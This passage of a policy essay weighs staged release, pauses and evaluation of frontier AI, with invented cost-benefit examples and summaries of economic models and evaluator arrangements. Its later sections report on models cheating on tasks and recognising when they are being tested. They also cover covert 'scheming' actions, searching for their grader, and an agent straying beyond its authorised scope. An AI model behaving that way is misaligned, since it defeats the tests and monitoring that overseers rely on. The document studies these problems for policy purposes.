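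Restricted release is easier to defend when the developer does not choose who gets access. Prakash and van der Linde would make regulators responsible for access and leave the problem of control to developers. Anthropic decided who could join Glasswing, and OpenAI runs Daybreak. A regulator could publish the conditions for entry, let rejected organisations appeal and require the developer to justify the restriction again after a few months. It could also reserve places for hospitals and for the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and pay for the staff they need to make repairs.

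A national regulator would probably favour its own country's organisations. The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, but most of the world's governments had no say in who was chosen. Their hospitals and power companies depend on Glasswing's members to share what they find, and on having someone who can install the repair before an attacker studies it.

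## When delay is worth its cost

When a developer holds back a useful AI system, people go without its benefits in the meantime. Waiting can be the better choice if a mistaken release would be hard to reverse and the developer could learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. A hospital that can switch off a faulty scheduling assistant loses little by trying it today. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has good reason to find out first what the model can do. But if nobody learns anything during the wait, the developer faces the same choice later, and people have missed the benefits in between.

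Delay can also be worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the harm, as the members of Project Glasswing did when they fixed software before attackers had a similar model.

### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that full use of an AI system would yield benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed, and in that case full release causes harm that costs *H*. On average, immediate release is worth:

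*100 − 0.1H*

The developer could instead limit the system to 5% of full use for the first year and test it. If the system is dangerous, the tests reveal this with probability *d* and the developer stops the release. This staged release is worth:

*0.5 − 0.005H + 90(1 − 0.1d) − 0.1(1 − d)H*

The first two terms are the benefit and the expected harm of the limited first year. The third is the value of nine years of full use, which follow unless the tests stop the release. The last is the expected harm from a danger that the tests miss. Staging is better than immediate release when:

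*H > (9.5 + 9d) ÷ (0.1d − 0.005)*

If the tests catch 70% of dangers, staging is better once *H* exceeds about 243, which is nearly two and a half times the most the system could ever yield. If they catch only 20%, *H* has to exceed about 753. The developer can also choose never to release the system, and that option has a value of zero.

| Chance that tests catch a danger | Staging beats immediate release when *H* is above | Never releasing beats staging when *H* is above |
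|---|---|---|
| 100% | 195 | 16,300 |
| 70% | 243 | 2,406 |
| 50% | 311 | 1,564 |
| 20% | 753 | 1,044 |

Better tests make staging the best choice over a wider range of *H*, extending it to both lower and higher values. If the tests' detection rate is below about 16%, staging is never the best of the three choices. Immediate release is then best if *H* is under 1,000, and not releasing at all is best if it is higher. Delaying for a year without using or testing the system has a value of 90 − 0.1*H*, which is 10 less than immediate release whatever the value of *H*.

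The example leaves out false alarms. If the tests wrongly stopped one safe system in ten, the threshold at a 70% detection rate would rise from 243 to about 368. The example also assumes that a stopped system is never released, but a developer might repair it and release it a year later, which would make staging more attractive.

A more serious problem is that the example assumes 5% of the use, in the limited first year, causes 5% of the harm. This is plausible for fraud, where each criminal does a little damage, but a single escaped agent could cause all of the harm. If even limited use risked the full harm, a staged release could never be better than an immediate one, and the developer would have to find the danger before anyone used the system.

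Nobody knows the true value of *H*, or whether 10% is the right figure, either. Adding up averages also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100, and it doesn't account for the fact that the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer. The calculation leaves out rivals as well.

### Three models and what they assume about learning

Economists have worked out more general versions of this choice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with its power, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should switch a sector when:

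*gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck*

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In this model, the only reason to wait is that a sector might be unable to switch back. If every sector could, *η* would be zero and the planner would adopt the technology wherever it was more productive.

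The planner learns by watching. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, according to the rule:

*change in μ per year = −λμ(1 − μ)*

The sectors that would lose the least in a disaster should adopt the technology first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. By the rule above, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

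A technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly only if its potential damage is larger than its output. This is because the damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt too early because part of the damage falls on other people. They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with sectors that should wait. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all uses would slow everyone down without correcting the order, but a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct it.

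The key assumption is that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people learn from use, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. People can then react sooner, and they also get the benefits earlier. The argument for faster adoption is stronger still if people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists harms of the kind Gans has in mind: misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to judge in a laboratory.

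Gans is convincing about those harms. No school could have learned from advance testing how its pupils would use a chatbot for homework over three years. He is less convincing about a danger that could do most of its damage the first time it appears, because people would learn about it too late to react. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) opposes a pause in development but recommends something close to staged release, with small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

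Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such an experiment. In the first of two periods, a developer can release its system to everyone or try it on a limited number of people. In the second, it releases the system fully or withdraws it. The chance that a trial reveals how harmful the system is depends on the number of testers, *m*:

*chance of learning = (m ÷ κ)<sup>α</sup>*

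*κ* is the number of testers needed to be sure of learning something, and *α* is between zero and one, so the first testers are the most informative. If *α* were 0.5, 1% of *κ* would give a 10% chance of learning something, and 25% would give a 50% chance.

Developers in this model are more optimistic than the rest of society and don't bear most of the harm, so they try systems on too many people and sometimes release ones they should withdraw. Making them pay for the harm doesn't fully solve the problem, because optimistic developers expect to owe little. A regulator could tax each developer according to its beliefs, but developers would lie about them. The best policy is for the regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial and, after seeing the results, whether to allow its release.

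This result supports the kind of release powers that Amodei and the British MPs propose, but it depends on how the economists set up the problem. In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that approval or compulsory testing would not be enough, and that testing combined with liability would come close to the ideal. In a separate paper, Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

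The 2026 model also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but not of open weights or of an attack method that a criminal has already learned. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of their trial, but it fits only partly because its main purpose was to give defenders a head start.

Charles Jones, another economist, asks how much danger is worth accepting. In his model, which Acemoglu and Lensman summarise, AI speeds up growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. If people who are already well off gain little from consuming more, faster growth isn't worth much risk of extinction. Nobody in the model learns about the danger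 over time, so it can help people decide whether to use AI but not how long to wait.

All these models concern the use or release of a technology. They are less helpful for deciding whether to delay training an AI system or using it inside a company. At those stages there are no customers to learn from, and the greatest danger may come before any release.

### The benefits people lose

Medicine is the most persuasive reason for speed. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He writes that his own father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If a cure arrives a year late, no later benefit can compensate the people who die in that year. Jones's reasoning about a second fortune doesn't apply to them, because they lose their lives rather than extra income.

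The loss is usually smaller than the length of the delay suggests. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which a better model may shorten but can't remove, and researchers can keep using the models they already have. A developer could also give medical researchers a new model early while blocking requests for help with cyberattacks, much as Acemoglu and Lensman would let the least dangerous sectors adopt a new technology first. This works only if the delay comes after training, since before then there is no new model to share.

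These replies justify a delay of weeks or months better than one of many years. Over a decade, even a small slowdown in medical research could lead to many deaths, and a supporter of a long pause has to argue that the danger from AI is large enough to outweigh them. That is harder to argue if Amodei's optimistic forecast is right, but anyone who doubts that AI will cure most diseases so soon should also expect a delay to do less harm.

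### Rivals and open-weight models

A developer's caution protects nobody if someone else releases an equally dangerous system. Suppose that in the invented example, when tests stop the first developer's release, a rival releases such a system half the time. This is equivalent to halving the detection rate. With tests that catch 70% of dangers, staging is then the better choice only when *H* exceeds about 422, instead of 243. If a rival always did so, staging would never be the better choice.

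Leading developers have little time before rivals catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead, although starting one training run six weeks late doesn't necessarily shorten the lead by that much.

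Others think the lead over China is more secure. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, also estimates a larger lead than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would keep advancing the frontier by itself. Catching up with a known result is easier than producing a new one, so a rival that stays 6 months behind by following others might fall further behind if it had to make the advances itself.

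The gap between closed and open-weight models has to be judged partly from benchmark scores. Özcan and colleagues relied on the 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, which is too old to plan by. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). A 12-point gap can't be converted directly into months, but all three open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a reasonable rough estimate for open weights as well. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter.

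A company that holds a model back can expect to gain months, not years, before rivals catch up. The restriction should start as soon as the model exists, because that time runs from when rivals begin working towards the same ability, whether or not the first developer has finished its tests.

Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that by delaying Mythos, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He values the lead partly because he thinks it helps the company raise standards. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that this also works to some extent from second place, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So by his account, losing some of the lead would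 weaken this influence but not end it.

A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Diario TI adds that he would limit China's remote access to data centres. These measures could allow more time for caution, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development of AI.

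### Capability that builds up during a pause

Another objection is that the first model after a pause could be far more capable than the last one before it, because chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. People would have less chance to study the steps in between, and they might face several new dangers at once.

Anthropic's six-week delay postponed one training run but did not stop the company's research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that such a delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Most of the lost time is recovered because the postponed run can use methods that researchers improved in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that the group's model slightly underestimates the effect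 of the delay.

The same estimate weakens the complaint about lost benefits, because a delay that holds back dangerous abilities by three days probably doesn't hold back useful ones by much more. Anthropic's six-week delay is better understood as time for security and safety work than as a way to slow AI down.

How much capability builds up during a pause depends on what the pause restricts. If it bans only the training of large models, the jump in capability when it ends could be large. If it also limits the computing power developers can spend on AI research, fewer new methods will accumulate. The AI Futures Project favours such caps over Amodei's capability thresholds. The world's stock of chips would still grow under a cap, so a government ending a pause would have to raise the limit in steps and let people examine each new model before the next.

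The objection doesn't show that a pause makes matters worse overall. Even if capabilities jump when the pause ends, a dangerous ability would normally arrive no earlier than without the pause, and people would have had longer to prepare. They would, however, have less experience with intermediate models. That matters most if, as Amodei believes, researchers learn about safety mainly by studying capable models. It matters less for security work, laws and institutions, which people can improve without a new model.

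### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone needs to slow AI down on purpose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and people's adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. Adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work, train staff and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes can kill. They expect society to have time to adjust, as it did to electricity.

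They also think it is a mistake to rely on keeping powerful models in a few hands, because someone will eventually copy or leak the technology, and in the meantime a small group has too much power. They would put more effort into resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents whoever has the models. For the hospital, that would mean up-to-date software, backups and staff who can work for a day without computers.

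Their view fits many of the harms that Gans describes, and hospitals would benefit from such precautions even if AI stopped improving. But the danger doesn't always come from the people who adopt a technology slowly. A criminal doesn't have to satisfy a regulator or retrain a workforce. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no customer had to adopt them first.

AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of AI. Freedom Bunker repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that Google was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to slow such self-improvement. Both companies have products to sell, and writing code is only part of research, but their statements concern work inside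 AI companies, where Narayanan and Kapoor's general rule is least likely to hold.

Adoption may be slow for the wrong reasons. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies hold back to avoid damage to themselves, so a use that mainly harms other people can spread quickly. Delay can also help resilience by giving a hospital, for example, time to install repairs.

### How much time, and for what

Amodei estimates a gain of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would have companies use that time to fix weaknesses in their monitoring, test environments and data handling, and to work on alignment so that models remain safe as they grow more capable. They would also improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and develop better tests.

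These tasks need different amounts of time. A company can close a gap in a test environment in weeks and will know when it has succeeded. Nobody knows how long it will take to make a system much cleverer than people reliably do what they intend, or how to tell when it does. Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The AI Futures Project could use the same comparison against him, since current models may differ almost as much from a superintelligence.

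Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Because the American lead is far shorter than the time needed, he concludes the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

His group therefore wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. American officials would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, developers would resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China by other means.

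Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. The answer would show whether the two camps disagree about the danger itself, which no treaty would settle, or mainly about whether China would agree to a pause and keep to it.

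Amodei's year or two is longer than the 6 to 12 months by which he says American models lead, so a slowdown confined to the United States could use up the whole lead before the work was done. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, and slowing frontier development in the United States might also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models. But if neither effect is large, he needs a deal with China almost as much as Lifland does.

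Amodei's specific measures would also cause a delay of well under a year, if the AI Futures Project's estimates are right. The group's model suggests that the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high, and the estimate for the compulsory wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He still supports that wait and would make it longer.

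To reach a year or two of delay, Amodei would have to get most of the time from his capability thresholds, and he has proposed no numbers for them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher than Lifland. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and describes Amodei's latest offer as slowing to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extremely capable system. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that system by at most 84 days.

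The canyon image assumes that there is an edge and that stopping the car does little harm compared with going over it. Someone who accepts both will want to stop even if a slower speed would give the driver more time to react. Amodei would dispute that the danger is fixed in advance like a canyon, because he thinks its size depends on how carefully people build AI. The disagreement could narrow if researchers showed that their alignment methods kept working on increasingly capable models without major changes. A year of such results would make Amodei's "year or two" more credible, while a year in which each new model needed a new fix would support Lifland's claim that the work will take much longer.

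## Why caution depends on reliable testing

Researchers need tests they trust to show that an alignment method still works on a stronger model. Most restrictions on AI also depend on testing, because someone has to measure whether the condition that triggers the restriction has been met. A poor measurement will block safe systems or let dangerous ones through.

False alarms and missed dangers both do harm. A false alarm can keep a useful system out of a hospital, and after several of them developers may stop taking the rule seriously. A missed danger can be worse than no test, because staff may give a model that passed access they would have refused an untested one. A stricter threshold doesn't help if nobody can tell which side of it a model is on. People who want more caution therefore have as much reason to care about the quality of tests as about the wording of rules, and a delay is worth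 much less when the tests done during it are weak.

### A finding that rested on 16 employees

Anthropic tries to judge when its models could automate research, including research on AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure progress. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

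METR (2026) found in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered no, up to 17% of their colleagues might have answered yes, at 95% confidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a major field supported that view. Anthropic reached a sound conclusion, but if it had been wrong, its evidence might not have shown the mistake.

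By the summer, Anthropic's models were closer to the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's August risk report and a good deal of other internal data. If evaluators with that much information can't be sure whether models have crossed the threshold, it doesn't give anyone a clear signal to act.

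A speed limit on AI progress would face the same difficulty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which is based partly on an index of benchmark scores. In the main analysis, the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A law that took effect at 1.5 times the earlier rate would apply under some of these analyses and not others.

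Some triggers avoid the problem by measuring something simpler than danger. Regulators can count the calculations used to train a model, as the EU and California do, or require a fixed waiting period. Such triggers are much easier to check, but they treat a harmless large model more strictly than a dangerous small one. They work best for deciding which models need closer examination, but that examination still has to be done.

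### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a tester gives an AI agent 300 independent tasks that might tempt it to exceed its permissions, and it never does. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is:

*chance of no failures = (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>*

When *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than about 1% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which says that after a run with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

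| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the agent might never fail. But 300 trials can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails once in 1,000 uses, because the second has a 74% chance of passing all 300.

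The number of trials a tester needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the agent sometimes books a meeting on the wrong day, an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may be good enough. If a single failure could start a cyberattack, even 3 million clean trials would still be consistent with one attack in a million uses. Nobody can run enough trials to rule out a very rare disaster, so a developer has to add other protection, such as narrow permissions and monitoring, or find evidence of how the model works internally.

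The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more information than a single trial. Customers will give the agent jobs that no tester thought of, and an attacker will look for wording that makes it fail, so the real failure rate can be higher than the calculated limit.

A rule therefore has to settle what happens when a test is inconclusive. The agent in the example would go ahead under a rule that stops only models shown to be dangerous, but might have to wait under one that allows only models shown to be safe. OpenAI took the second approach in August 2026, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Without a test that can show that a safe model is safe, that approach amounts to an indefinite pause.

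### Cheating, faulty problems and models that recognise tests

A tester also has to tell success from failure, which is harder when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR published three figures for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

How testers score cheating can determine whether a company has to strengthen its safeguards. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those 20 attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If a policy requires stronger safeguards at 55%, only the last method would trigger that requirement. The lowest score fairly measures what the model did honestly, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried, and the cheating is itself a reason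 for concern.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after human programmers screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

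OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. The faulty tests made models look weaker than they were, while the leaked problems made them look stronger. Nobody can correct the scores by subtracting one error from the other. Many people had studied this benchmark for a year and a half. A private test of dangerous abilities gets far less scrutiny, so its mistakes could easily go unnoticed for longer.

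Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published experiments on "scheming", in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another aim. They counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

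OpenAI warned that the thirtyfold drop might be partly due to the models getting better at noticing when they were being tested. The remaining failures are also easy to miss. At a rate of 0.4%, a test with 300 trials would find no covert actions about 30% of the time.

Later results made that warning more serious. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that test awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the program that would grade them and reasoned about what it would reward. A model took more harmful covert actions when researchers removed its awareness of the test, and fewer when they added awareness. This is stronger evidence than the rise alone, because it suggests that some models behave well in a test partly because they know they are being tested.

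Researchers often detect this awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they would miss a model that recognised the test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Companies and evaluators often have to argue that if a model had a hidden fault, they would probably have found it. Anthropic reasoned this way about Mythos Preview, though it was only "moderately confident" in the claim, and METR did so in its first Frontier Risk Report. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues in an essay that neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support such claims. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether another team can find it. This shows how well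 auditors find planted faults, but a fault that arises during training may be harder to find.

These findings mainly make good test results less reassuring, and none of them shows that today's models are hiding dangerous plans. Bad test results remain informative, because a model that misbehaves when it may know that people are watching could well misbehave when it thinks they aren't. Current tests therefore provide better evidence for imposing a restriction than for lifting one. OpenAI had enough evidence to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when the model strayed outside its authorised scope in internal tests, but a clean result would not have been equally good evidence that it was safe.

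The Commons committee wants repeat assessments, and AISI suggests doing them when a model passes the previous state of the art, when its developer connects it to new tools, or when outside research makes it more capable. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may need another test once it can run programs and search the web.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Someone who accepts that the tests are weak could conclude either that lawmakers should wait for better ones or that waiting is too risky. Two papers from 2025 are closer on this question than their titles suggest.

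In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster. They favour incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release and protection for independent researchers. The three experts who led California's working group are co-authors, and SB 53, with its published frameworks and incident reports, takes much the same approach.

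Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence can become a way to avoid acting. They compare AI with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. They still value evidence, and say the first task of regulators is to help people find, study and debate the risks of AI. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals that would do this.

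Both papers therefore support rules that produce evidence. It is harder to decide what to do about a serious danger while the evidence is incomplete, and who must supply the proof. If a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the company gains by studying the danger as little as possible. Requiring the company to show that the model is safe gives it a reason to study the danger well, though a small company may not be able to afford the studies.

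The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report is meant to inform governments and doesn't recommend specific policies.

A law that names a specific test can lock in a bad measure. For example, a law passed in 2025 and triggered by SWE-bench Verified scores would have depended on a benchmark that OpenAI disowned a few months later. This risk is a good reason to keep particular tests out of statutes, but it does much less to justify having no statute at all.

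The amount of evidence lawmakers need for a rule should depend on how much of a burden it imposes and how much harm waiting could do. A duty to report incidents or let outsiders inspect a training run is a fairly light burden and helps everyone learn, so it requires little proof of danger. A ban on training requires much more, since it would deny people the benefits of a new model. Casper and his colleagues have the stronger argument when a danger could do most of its harm the first time it appears, because proof might then come only after that harm was done.

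In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that the current discussion of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims has started in the wrong place. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants outside researchers to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists elsewhere could reach their own conclusions, and the public could judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

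### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside testers have usually received a model when it is finished or nearly finished, sometimes with only a few days to examine it. That is too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal tests, as in the Hugging Face attack. A tester with only the finished model also can't easily tell whether it behaves well in general or has learned to pass tests.

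An embedded evaluator can look at the training itself. Suppose a company rewards a model for completing tasks without noticing that some of the rewarded attempts cheated. The finished model may hide its habit of cheating when it recognises a test, but an evaluator could find the rewarded cheating in the training records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow how a company makes its decisions, talk to its staff and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

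Apollo Research also argues for using outside testers. A developer knows its own training runs far better than any outsider, but detecting a deceptive model takes skills that the developer doesn't need for building products. An outside group can develop those skills and use them at several companies. It can also inspect secret material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo provides this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the argument, and it admits that the benefit of pooling expertise depends on many developers taking part.

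### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

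These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on. It now plans three levels of access:

- At the first, evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
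- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Only METR has the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's work with Accenture is also at an early stage. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

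OpenAI had tried a smaller version that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its offices to examine how it monitors its own agents. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, where they could read internal code and documents, and could speak to some technical staff. They found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed them, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

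On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements were part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz describe what each organisation will examine. The table compares these agreements with the earlier arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms of publication |
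|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Monitoring of OpenAI's agents | Broad summary; OpenAI could make redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
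| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

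Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them, which answers part of Cotra's complaint. The second claim depends on models not recognising the tests, but evidence on the first and third comes from training records and internal use.

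### Whether six people are enough

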